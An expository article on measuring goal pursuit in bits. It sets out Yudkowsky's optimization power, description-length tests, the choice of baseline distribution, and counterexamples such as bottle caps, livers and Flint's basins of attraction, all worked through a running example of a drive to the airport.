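# Measuring goal pursuit in bits: optimization power and description length

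## Outcomes, preferences, baselines and bits

Several proposals try to measure, in bits, how strongly a system pursues a goal. A thermostat that keeps a room near 20 °C and a chess champion who wins nearly every game both seem to pursue one, and the aim is to measure both on the same scale. The problem belongs to agent foundations, a small field that looks for mathematical definitions of words such as "agent", "goal" and "optimization". Most proposals so far have appeared in forum posts, and a handful in papers. One family of proposals measures how improbable such a good result would be if nobody were trying to achieve it. The other measures how much shorter a description of the system's behaviour becomes when it mentions a goal.

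Both families put numbers on an idea from the philosophy of mind, the intentional stance. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use its constitution and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume it will behave as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, we credit it with the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and predict that it will act rationally on them. An intentional system, in Dennett's terms, is anything whose behaviour this last strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. In his illustration, an eavesdropper hears a woman on the telephone repeat that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss and a bottle of wine, and predicts that a car will pull up and two people will get out. A Martian who tracks every particle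 reaches the same prediction only by calculating each intersection and near collision on the way. The strategy also "works" on a lectern, if we credit it with a wish to stay exactly where it is. Dennett answered that this wish gives us no predictive power we lacked before, because we already knew what the lectern would do and tailored the wish to fit. Attributing a goal is therefore useful to the extent that it improves our predictions, and the size of that improvement at least sounds like a quantity.

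### A drive to the airport

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2008 essays are the starting point for much of the later work, gave a similar example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He is in an unfamiliar city, and a friend offers to drive him to the airport. Yudkowsky cannot tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight at each intersection, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. He would predict the same if the friend's house were in another part of town and every turn were different. He can make this prediction without a map because he knows that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city.

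The original story has no numbers, so suppose that the driver passes exactly ten junctions and can only go left or right at each. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 possible routes, each written as a string of ten letters, such as LRRLLRLLRR. Suppose that 4 of these routes end at the airport. This example is small enough to work out every measure by hand.

### Outcomes, preferences and utilities

An outcome is a way things can turn out, described in as much detail as the problem needs. For the driver, we could count 1,024 outcomes (the routes) or only two ("airport" and "elsewhere"). Either works, but we have to choose the level of detail before counting, and some of the measures depend on that choice.

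A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. Decision theorists usually require it to be complete and transitive, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out as axioms. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two outcomes, with ties allowed. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. In the passenger's simple ordering, the four airport routes tie for first and all the others tie for last.

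A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. If only the order of the numbers matters, any other numbers in the same order work equally well, and their averages are meaningless. The Encyclopedia's example compares two even gambles, one between options with utilities 2 and 4 and the other between options with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

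To get numbers we can average, we need to know how the agent chooses under risk. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday, we can offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the lottery is as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, or 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. With utilities assigned this way, the person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

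The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, though. The rule u′ = 4u + 1 puts Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5, and these numbers represent the same preferences. Any positive multiplier and any added constant would also preserve them. For the same reason, one agent's numbers can't be compared with another's. Two people can make identical choices among the three cities, including lotteries over them, even if one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

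This means we cannot compare the thermostat with the champion by how much utility each has gained. If one system has gained 5 units and another 50, we cannot tell which did more, because a change of units could reverse the result. Probabilities have a fixed zero and scale, so a one-in-a-thousand event has the same probability whatever the units of utility. This is a large part of the appeal of measuring goal pursuit by improbability.

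### Policies and baselines

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, for every history of observations. For a driver, "go left every time", "toss a coin at each junction" and "take the quickest open road to the airport" are all policies. A policy also determines what the driver would have done if a road had been closed. Two drivers can therefore take the same route under very different policies, one because she knows the city and the other by luck. A measure based only on the outcome of that trip gives both drivers the same score, but one based on policies can distinguish them if their policies are known.

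Calling a result improbable also requires a baseline distribution, meaning the probabilities that outcomes or policies would have if no one were pursuing the goal. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky described it as a prior measure "in the absence of optimization" and noted that for a finite set of outcomes it could be a simple count. For the driver, counting gives each route a probability of 1/1,024, the same as flipping a fair coin at every junction.

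A commenter under the airport essay raised an objection that shows why the baseline matters. We cannot calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers either, but we know that it will end up in the hole, so the commenter asked whether gravity is a genius. A ball that nobody aims ends up in the hole almost every time, so its arrival there is hardly improbable, whereas a car that nobody steers towards the airport mostly ends up elsewhere. But this reply assumes a baseline that already includes gravity and the slope of the table. If we had compared the ball's final position with a point drawn at random from the whole table, its arrival in the hole would have seemed improbable. The coin-tossing driver involves a similar assumption, since real aimless drivers probably keep to the main roads, which tend to lead to airports.

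### Counting improbability in bits

Improbabilities soon become awkward to write down. Yudkowsky remarked that one would need far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms make such numbers manageable. They also fit the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, which Claude Shannon gave as a reason for using them in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). The number of possible messages on two cards is the square of the number on one, so its logarithm doubles. With base 2, the unit is the binary digit, or bit, a word Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit, and N relays have 2^N joint positions and store N bits.

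An event of probability p counts for −log₂ p bits. Heads on a fair coin is 1 bit, a one-in-eight event is 3 bits and a one-in-a-million event is just under 20. When independent events occur together, their probabilities multiply and their bits add. For example, a one-in-eight event (3 bits) and a one-in-four event (2 bits) have a joint probability of one in thirty-two (5 bits). A 20-bit event has twice as many bits as a 10-bit event but is about a thousand times as improbable.

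The same logarithm measures the length of messages. Telegraphers gave the commonest English letter, E, the shortest signal, a single dot, and longer signals to rare letters such as Q. Suppose there are four possible messages with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An efficient code writes them as 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where one message stops. The code lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, in each case −log₂ of the message's probability, and the average is 1.75 bits where a code that ignored the probabilities would need 2. (Where the probabilities are not powers of one half, the lengths come out fractional, and a real code has to round or pack several messages together.)

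Conversely, any such code implies a probability of 2^(−L) for each message of length L. Choosing a code is therefore nearly the same as assuming a distribution, which is why the improbability of an outcome and the length of a description can both be measured in bits.

What if the code assumes the wrong probabilities? The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the expected number of extra bits one pays for coding samples of a distribution P with a code built for another distribution Q:

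D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)), with the sum running over all items x.

A coin that always lands heads needs no message, but a code built for a fair coin uses 1 bit per toss, so the divergence is 1 bit per toss. The order of the two distributions matters. A code built for the coin that always lands heads has no codeword for tails, so its expected message length on a fair coin is infinite.

### The shortest program

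Kolmogorov complexity measures description length without the probabilities that the code has needed so far. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because very few strings of that length have a program much shorter than the string itself.

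Dennett used the idea to explain when a pattern is real. The pictures in *Real Patterns* (1991) consist of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so that five black bars appear. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and listing the few dots that break the pattern takes far fewer. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern exists in the data if some description is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find it. Dennett required the system for naming pictures to be general, which rules out the trick of calling them A to F and sending a single letter. A system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots needs names as long as 900 bits. The same trick is possible with goals in place of pictures.

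An imperfect pattern can still save bits. Suppose noise has flipped a quarter of the dots. A code that gives a probability of 3/4 to the colour that the bars predict uses about 0.4 bits for each dot that fits and 2 bits for each that does not. The whole picture then takes about 730 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the bars. In much the same way, a driver's destination can help to describe their route even if they sometimes take a wrong turning.

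K depends on the choice of machine, which matters for small examples. If a program of 300 bits lets machine A run everything written for machine B, then no string's complexity on A can exceed its complexity on B by more than 300 bits. This allowance is the same for every string, so the theory treats it as an additive constant. It is negligible for a string of a billion bits, but for a route of ten letters it outweighs everything else. The claim that LLLLLLLLLL is a simpler route than LRRLLRLLRR therefore depends on a particular machine, however natural that machine may seem. No algorithm computes K for every string, so in practice people estimate it.

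The simplicity prior converts these lengths into probabilities in the same way as the code lengths above, so an item whose shortest program has length K gets a weight of about 2^(−K). An item of complexity 10 gets a weight of about 1/1,024, and an item of complexity 13 gets an eighth of that. The choice of machine matters here too. If switching machines can change K by up to 300 bits, it can change the weights by a factor of up to 2^300.

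### Two questions about one trip

The driver has reached the airport by one of the four good routes. To measure how small a target the driver hit, we use the passenger's preference ordering and the coin-tossing baseline to calculate how often an aimless driver would have done at least this well. Like the passenger's prediction, the result doesn't depend on which particular turns the driver took.

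Goal pursuit can be measured by how much the goal shortens the description of the route. Spelling out the ten letters takes one bit each. The alternative is to state that the driver was heading for the airport and then add only what this leaves open, counting the bits used for both. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky says that treating a system as an optimizer has predictive benefit only if a message about what the mind wants and how powerful it is shortens the description of later events by more than the message's own length. Dennett's lectern fails this test because "it stays put" is already shorter than any description that adds a wish to stay put.

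## Optimization power: the improbability of doing at least this well

Yudkowsky's measure of how small a target an outcome hits takes three steps. *Measuring Optimization Power* first ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences. It then adds up the baseline probability of every outcome at least as good as the one that happened, including that outcome itself. Finally it takes minus log base 2 of the sum. In symbols, the optimization power of an outcome x is

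OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x), with P the baseline distribution.

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an agent achieves the second best of eight outcomes. If the eight are equally likely under the baseline, the chance of doing at least this well is 2/8, which corresponds to 2 bits of optimization power.

| Outcome achieved | Baseline chance of doing at least this well | Bits |
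|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3.00 |
| 2nd | 2/8 | 2.00 |
| 3rd | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| 4th | 4/8 | 1.00 |
| 5th | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| 6th | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| 7th | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0.00 |

On the trip to the airport, a coin-tossing driver would arrive with probability 4/1,024, or 1/256, so a driver who gets there scores 8 bits. The score uses the probability of doing "at least as good" as the actual result because the probability of the exact route can't distinguish success from failure. Every route has a baseline probability of 1/1,024 and would score 10 bits by itself, whether or not it reached the airport, so the preference ordering is needed to tell good routes from bad ones.

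The maximum score depends on how rare the best outcomes are, so no driver can score more than 8 bits on this trip. In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. If both settings are equally likely, forcing the switch to the right one scores 1 bit, because the measure depends only on how often the baseline does at least as well, not on how much better the good outcome is.

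Yudkowsky used the switch to connect the measure with entropy, which is roughly the number of bits needed to specify the exact state of a system. Setting the switch removes one bit of uncertainty about its state. The second law of thermodynamics then requires a bit of entropy to go elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so the world becomes more orderly in the ways that matter to us even though its total entropy has not fallen. An agent that cared equally about every photon could never make this trade, and on Yudkowsky's account it could not optimize anything.

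### Actions and plans

A single outcome can also score well by luck. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that games range from fair roulette, where intelligence makes no difference, through blackjack to chess and Go. Suppose a gambler bets on 17 at a wheel with 37 pockets, and 17 comes up. The baseline chance of winning is 1/37, so the win scores 5.2 bits, even though it took no skill.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* deals with this by scoring the action. The optimization power of an action is the average of the outcomes' scores, weighted by the probabilities that the action gives them:

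OP(a) = Σ P(x | a) · OP(x).

Betting on 17 scores 5.2 bits once in 37 times and nothing otherwise, which averages about 0.14 bits. Betting on a number picked at random has the same average, so by this version of the measure the gambler has done no better than the baseline.

Another way to score a plan, suggested by Yudkowsky, is to ask how improbable it is to find one with at least as high an expected utility among all possible plans. This requires knowing the plan's likely consequences and having a utility function as well as a preference ordering.

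The two versions can give different numbers for the same decision. Suppose roadworks sometimes block the way, so the four good routes reach the airport with chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, while the other 1,020 never do. A coin-tossing driver then arrives with probability 3/1,024, so an arrival scores 8.4 bits. Taking the best route scores 0.9 × 8.4, or about 7.6 bits, as an action, but 10 bits as a plan, since only 1 plan in 1,024 has an expected utility that high. The plan still scores 10 bits if roadworks stop the driver that day.

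Yudkowsky extended the idea to devices. Few people want a Toyota Corolla for its own sake, but if we measure how useful cars are for getting what we do want, we can call a Corolla a highly optimized arrangement of parts.

### What the baseline itself scores

A process that does no optimizing can still score above 0 bits on average. Choosing at random among the eight outcomes in the table gives an average of 1.09 bits, because only the worst outcome scores zero. In the airport example the average is much closer to zero, about 0.03 bits, because an aimless driver scores 8 bits once in 256 trips and 0 otherwise.

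With a finer ranking the average rises towards a limit. Suppose there are very many outcomes, none of them tied and none with much probability of its own. The baseline lands in the best half of its own distribution half the time and in the best quarter a quarter of the time, and in general it scores more than t bits with probability 2^(−t). The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under this curve:

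∫₀^∞ 2^(−t) dt = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits.

A process that merely follows the baseline averages 1.44 bits and scores above 1 bit half the time, regardless of what the outcomes are or how the baseline distributes probability over them. If the passenger ranked all 1,024 routes by how close to the terminal they end, with no ties, the coin-tossing driver's average would rise from 0.03 bits to 1.44 without any change in the driving.

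An extra 1.44 bits hardly matters to a score of 100, but it matters a good deal when we compare weak optimizers or add up scores over many tasks. A hundred finely ranked tasks done at random score about 144 bits in total. The obvious correction is to subtract what the baseline would have scored. A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes what amounts to this. It treats a distribution's average score against itself as a kind of entropy, and subtracts the entropy of the action's results from the action's average score. With fine rankings every such entropy is 1.44 bits, so the corrected score is the ordinary score minus 1.44, and the baseline gets zero. The corrected scale is still lopsided, because it has no fixed upper limit but can't go below −1.44 bits, even for an agent that always steers towards the worst outcome.

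### Surprise as evidence of an optimizer

Yudkowsky also interpreted the number as how surprised we should be by a result this good if there were no optimizer. He concluded that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimization processes.

This reading answers a worry raised by a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. If the score measures surprise, then a programmer who writes an optimization algorithm and knows exactly where it will end up should give it a score of zero. Another commenter replied that the surprise is conditional on there being no optimizer. The programmer's knowledge of the algorithm therefore does not affect the score, just as the driver's score stays at 8 bits when the passenger learns that she drives to the airport every day.

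Inferring an optimizer from an improbable result is less secure. A commenter under Yudkowsky's original essay argued that this inference has the same fault as p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if some hypothesis is true, and 2^(−OP) is the p-value for the hypothesis that nobody is optimizing. It leaves out how probable the result would be if somebody were. In the commenter's example, we know in advance that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though the chance of doing at least that well without one is only 1/1,024.

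The objection is correct. To weigh the evidence we need a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what happened if there is an optimizer divided by its probability if there is none. In the commenter's case the first probability is zero, so the ratio is zero too.

The commenter accepted that Yudkowsky's reading might work if an optimizer were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. To check this with the fine ranking used above, suppose an optimizer is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100 bits. Its chance of scoring between 10 and 11 is then 1 in 100, while the chance without an optimizer is 1/1,024 − 1/2,048 = 1/2,048. The ratio is about 20 to 1 in favour of an optimizer, far less than the 1,024 to 1 you would get from the raw score. Each further bit doubles the ratio, as Yudkowsky's reading requires. But a score between 5 and 6 bits has a probability of 1/64 without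 an optimizer and 1/100 with one, so it counts slightly against an optimizer, even though the chance of scoring that high without one is at most 1 in 32.

We also have to combine the likelihood ratio with how plausible an optimizer was beforehand. A driver who wants to reach the airport almost certainly will, so an arrival favours that hypothesis over aimless driving by about 256 to 1. If we had thought that only one car in a thousand was heading for the airport and the rest were choosing turns by coin toss, the odds after seeing one arrive would be about 1 to 4. This assumes that we fixed the goal in advance. If we picked it after seeing the route, we could make any route look successful, which Yudkowsky's test of message length is meant to prevent.

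### Power, effort and intelligence

Even when we are sure that an agent with known preferences produced the result, a high score doesn't tell us that the agent is clever. The economist Robin Hanson commented that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, and asked what distinguishes them from intelligence on this measure. A passenger who cannot read a map but can pay for a taxi gets the same 8 bits as a skilled driver. Another commenter called wealth a way of outsourcing intelligence, since people can buy a phone that smart engineers designed instead of designing one themselves. That may explain where the bits came from, but it implies that the buyer didn't supply them.

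A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that the measure considers only which state the world reaches, not how it gets there. In the commenter's example, which doesn't even involve money, an agent can press one of two buttons. One produces the best possible world by the agent's preferences, and the other produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, yet pressing the first may score hundreds of bits more. That gap depends on a baseline without buttons. If the baseline were a random press of one of the two, the best world would score 1 bit and the taco 0. Most of the credit would then go to whoever built the buttons, which seems right.

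The number of attempts is also missing. One critic of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the formula has no place for the number of trials, and that it seems to depend on the size of the problem more than on anything else. With fine rankings we can work out what blind trials would buy. A process that draws n outcomes from the baseline and keeps the best of them scores, on average,

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / ln 2 ≈ log₂ n + 0.83 bits.

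One trial gives the 1.44 bits found above. A thousand give 10.8 and a million give 20.8, so each extra bit requires doubling the number of trials. A score of 15 bits could therefore come from a good idea or from tens of thousands of blind guesses, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Reaching 100 bits by blind guessing would take about 10^30 trials, which is infeasible in practice. So a very high score shows that some process better than blind guessing contributed to the result, though that process may have taken place in the agent's past or in the people who built its tools.

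Some problems seem harder than others with the same score, even for methods that are not blind. Another commenter compared a landscape with one hill to one of the same size with many. A climber can reach the top of the single hill by always going up, but finding the highest of many peaks requires some way of leaving the lower ones. Both climbers get the same number of bits if the two summits are equally rare among points drawn at random.

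Yudkowsky answered that this was a question about effort, which he wasn't trying to measure. A problem's difficulty depends on who is searching, because one mind may need only a short program to solve a problem that another can't solve. For the same reason, he separated optimization power from what impresses people. If a programmer sees an obvious program that solves a thousand problems, she will be no more impressed by the thousand solutions than by the program. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, was a single achievement for its programmers, but the machine still had to search for good moves in every game. A count of bits per game and an estimate of human ingenuity will differ in such cases, and Yudkowsky thought the bits were more basic.

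He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and told Hanson that he didn't equate it with raw bits in an arbitrary domain. "Efficient" means using little time, computation and material, which counts against the million blind guesses and the hired taxi. "Cross-domain" means succeeding at many kinds of problem, which counts against Deep Blue. The definition answers Hanson's objection, because under it wealth can raise someone's optimization power without raising their intelligence. But it doesn't provide a way to measure intelligence, because it gives no unit for efficiency or for breadth across domains.

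Older definitions of intelligence already contained the same ideas. Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, quotes Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who defined intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like an immense search space. Finding one of the few adequate solutions in an immense space scores high in bits, and "rapidly" adds the time the search takes. The essay also quotes Ray Kurzweil's definition, which mentions the best use of limited resources, including time.

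Combining bits and resources in one number is awkward, however. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the bits by the resources used. Richard Kennaway, commenting on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), a repost of the original essay, wondered whether the right quantity was bits per second, but then noticed that this makes the score proportional to clock speed, and that running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent. A commenter under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* objected to the division itself. Something is a resource for an agent only if the agent could have used it for another of its goals, so the denominator depends on what the agent wants. The commenter also argued that once we consider everything the agent wants, it makes no sense to ask how efficient it was, because any waste it cares about has already lowered the result.

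### Bottle caps

All these objections concern agents that at least seem to be pursuing something. Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), asked about a lid screwed onto a bottle of water. Without the lid the water would probably evaporate or spill, and with it the water stays in. If the chance of the water still being there after a year without a lid is one in a thousand, the lid scores about 10 bits for keeping it in, 2 more than the driver. But the lid isn't optimizing anything. It is a rigid object, made by someone who wanted the water to stay in the bottle. (Filan credits the example to Abram Demski.)

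Yudkowsky can reply, as Filan acknowledged, that the lid fails the test of description length, as Dennett's lectern does, because "a rigid object of this shape" is simpler than any account of its aims. Filan was uneasy with this defence because he thought a system should still count as an optimizer if it pursues a goal imperfectly in ways we can predict from its source code. He therefore added the example of his liver, which is too complicated to describe simply. Without it he would be dead and his bank balance would be much lower, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. On a test that compares the result with what would have happened without the organ, the liver is very good at optimizing his bank balance, which is absurd.

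One proposed fix was to count the lid and the liver as products of an optimizer and credit whatever made them. Filan replied that this would also put the Earth's crust downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns. He wanted a definition based on a system's internal workings. For example, we can recognize gradient ascent, an algorithm that repeatedly takes a small step uphill, as an optimizer because its instructions show that each step tends to improve the result. His practical aim was to find out, before running a trained neural network, whether it might carry out an optimization of its own.

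The comparison can also give a low score to someone who is steering well. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a later post by Filan, borrows a device from the philosophy of moral responsibility. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts on her own decision, but another person would have made her do the same thing if she had wavered. Suppose a second passenger in the car knows the way and would grab the wheel at the first wrong turn, but never has to. The driver steers as well as before, but the car would have arrived without her steering, so she scores about 0 bits against that baseline.

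### Reaching the target from many starting points

One commenter on the bottle cap example imagined a superintelligent cap with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on its bottle. Left undisturbed on a shelf, it would do no better than an ordinary cap, but it would do better if somebody tried to take it off.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) uses this kind of difference to define an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way. Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If we replace the guess with another number halfway through, the program still ends at 1.414. Similarly, a team of builders recovers if someone removes a wall overnight. Billiard balls on a table don't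 recover, since moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

The bottle cap fails Flint's test because there is no larger set for the water to move in from. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, and if we put one molecule outside, nothing brings it back. Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is the part that optimizes. A person trying to make money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. Flint compares the question to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

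In the airport example, a car that follows a fixed list of turns, LRRLLRLLRR, and happens to end at the airport scores the same 8 bits as the driver. But if a closed road forces one wrong turn, the list is probably useless from then on, while the driver finds another route.

Some very simple systems pass Flint's test. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley passes because it gets there from anywhere on the slopes, and does so again after a push. Flint accepts this and calls it a weak case. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the ball also gets there when a barrier blocks the slope. The system is then more robust, though a single flipped bit in the robot's memory could now disrupt it. Flint proposes to measure robustness by how many ways we can disturb a system without diverting it, and how large those disturbances can be. This gives a profile of the system rather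 than a single number we could compare with the driver's 8 bits. We could get a figure in bits by comparing the size of the basin with the size of the target, but to measure those sizes we would have to decide how much weight to give each starting point, such as how often the driver starts from each corner of town.

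## Choosing the baseline distribution

The same trip scores differently against different baselines. The driver scores 8 bits against a car that turns at random. If we compare her instead with ordinary drivers, half of whom would find the airport from the same starting point, her arrival scores 1 bit. The passenger knew where she was heading and how well she drives, so he was almost certain that they would arrive. The arrival scores about 0 bits against his forecast.

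Without a baseline, a preference ordering is still enough to tell whether a system is moving towards better states. But *Order-theoretic optimization* points out that we typically need something more, such as a probability measure or a utility function, to say that one trajectory is optimizing more strongly than another.

Yudkowsky's phrase "in the absence of optimization" doesn't specify which probabilities to use. Taken literally, it describes a world without any optimizers, which would have no roads and no airport. In the summary in MinibearRex's repost of the essay, only the process we are measuring is absent, so the roads and the airport remain, and so does the passenger, who can phone for a taxi.

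### Equal weight on every state

Counting outcomes, as Yudkowsky suggested, seems neutral, but the result depends on how we divide the world into outcomes.

| List of outcomes for the driver | Share that are arrivals | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The airport, elsewhere | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| The airport, 15 other districts | 1/16 | 4.00 |
| Three airport terminals, 15 other districts | 3/18 | 2.58 |
| 1,024 routes | 4/1,024 | 8.00 |

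Splitting the places the driver wanted to avoid into more outcomes raises her score, while splitting the airport lowers it. A baseline that assigns its own probabilities to outcomes doesn't have this problem. If a car steered by coin tosses reaches the airport once in 256 trips, its chances of ending at each of the three terminals still add up to 1/256.

A 2012 criticism of the measure gives a starker example. An agent has to print a whole number and prefers small ones, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are 10^10 possible numbers and the agent scores 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer it scores 66, though the answer is just as obvious. Counting outcomes that never happen can also raise the score. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined listing "the laws of physics continue unbroken" alongside a huge number of ways of breaking them. If we listed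 1,023 ways, we could credit a stone with 10 bits for obeying the laws.

Another question in the 2012 criticism is whether the list of outcomes should include gambles. When the only outcomes are "airport" and "elsewhere", an arrival scores 1 bit. If the list also includes every gamble between the two, with equal weight on each chance of arriving from 0 to 100%, then a 99% chance of arriving scores 6.6 bits, because 1% of the gambles are at least as good, and a certain arrival scores infinitely many bits. This is awkward because a gamble is supposed to express our uncertainty about which outcome will happen, but here it counts as an outcome itself.

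Leaving gambles off the list and averaging the scores, as the version of the measure for actions does, also has a drawback. Suppose eight equally likely outcomes have utilities from 0 to 7. A gamble with even odds of the best outcome (3 bits) and the fourth best (1 bit) averages 2 bits, the same as the second best for certain. If the utility of the best outcome rises to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far more attractive than the second best, but both still score 2 bits.

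Some trivial actions get enormous scores if the baseline gives equal weight to every exact arrangement of the world's particles, even though physics makes this seem a natural way to divide the world into states. Freezing water at its melting point reduces the number of possible arrangements by a factor equivalent to nearly 4 bits per molecule, so someone who wants one ice cube and puts a tray in the freezer would score more than 10^24 bits. Equal weights make sense when something about the situation makes the states equally likely, as a thorough shuffle does for the order of a pack of cards.

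### Random actions and doing nothing

Another approach is to choose the agent's actions at random and let the world respond as it normally would. This requires a list of possible actions, but not of possible worlds. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) sets its zero point this way. An agent that picks actions uniformly at random scores 0, one that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, and one that does worse than random scores below 0.

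The baseline also depends on how finely the actions are described. The driver's 8 bits assume someone who tosses a coin at each junction but otherwise drives normally. If the wheel and pedals moved at random instead, the car would probably leave the road before reaching a junction. If it reached the next junction only once in a thousand attempts, getting through all ten would be worth about 100 bits. The score for reaching the airport would then rise from 8 to about 108 bits, nearly all of it for staying on the road. A commenter on *Meaning and Agency*, a 2023 essay by Abram Demski, made a similar point about a child who struggles to pick something up. An adult would probably do even worse if they had to choose the force in each muscle or the timing of each nerve impulse.

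The choice of baseline actions also determines how much credit an agent gets for its position. According to the 2012 criticism, an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, which is acceptable because the aim is to measure how powerful a system actually is. This result holds if we compare the kingdom with one that has no king. But if we compare the king with someone who issues random decrees from the same throne, he gets credit only for choosing better decrees than chance would, and the peasant may well score higher.

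Similarly, if the baseline is random signals leaving the brain, an arm paralysed by damage outside the brain doesn't lower a person's score, because random signals wouldn't move the arm either. The same disability does lower the score if the damage is in the brain itself.

For the baseline, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests using our beliefs about what would happen if we did nothing or took some default action. This fits one commenter's intuition that someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 deserves more credit than someone who had $1,000,000 all along and did nothing.

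The score depends on what counts as doing nothing. If the driver sits in the car and touches none of the controls, the car never reaches the airport, so an arrival scores infinitely many bits. If she stays at home, the passenger takes a taxi and arrives, say, nine times in ten, so the same arrival scores 0.15 bits. This baseline also gives no credit for keeping still when that is the right choice. A goalkeeper who saves a penalty by staying in the middle scores 0 bits, because a goalkeeper who did nothing would have saved it too.

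### Ordinary competence

People often judge a performance against what a typical person would have done. Yudkowsky described this baseline in *Measuring Optimization Power* when he discussed "obvious" solutions. A solution that people find without apparent effort doesn't seem improbable to them, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would hardly ever find it. When we presume a base level of intelligence, we measure only how improbable it is to do better.

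He thought this was one reason people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress. The programs of the time would have scored many bits against random noise but almost none against the obvious human solution, because they usually did worse than that solution.

A baseline of ordinary drivers is comparatively easy to measure, since we can ask a thousand drivers to find the airport and count how many succeed. But the score depends on who those drivers are. If satellite navigation raises their success rate from 50% to 99%, our driver's score falls from 1 bit to about 0.01 without any change in her driving. It helps to report her score against the coin-tossing baseline as well. At the 50% success rate, ordinary drivers are 128 times as likely to arrive as the coin-tosser, which accounts for 7 of her 8 bits on that baseline, and her advantage over ordinary drivers accounts for the other bit.

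### Removing the agent from one's beliefs

We could also use our actual beliefs about the world as the baseline, removing only the agent. A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* does this for a room-tidying robot. Suppose we think the room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. If the room ends up tidy with the robot there, the robot scores 11 bits. The more confident we are that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy, the higher the score.

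The 2012 criticism describes a difficulty that arises even in cases like this. A full description of a world includes whether the robot is in it, so a tidy room with a robot and a tidy room without one are different states. The baseline covers only worlds without the robot, so to compare them with the actual world, we have to ignore some details and treat two rooms as the same "apart from" the robot. This is easy enough when the robot is standing in a corner, but much harder when a system has changed almost everything around it.

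Demski's objection in *Meaning and Agency* is more general. The passenger expects to arrive whichever turns the driver takes, so measured against his actual beliefs, she scores about 0 bits. For her to score 8 bits, he has to forget that she is steering towards anything, while keeping his beliefs about the roads and the car. But to do that, he must already know which part of his picture of the world is the agent. Demski suspected that an algorithm for this selective forgetting would need an "agency detector". If so, we have to find the agent before we can calculate its score, and we can only use the measure to check an agent we already suspect.

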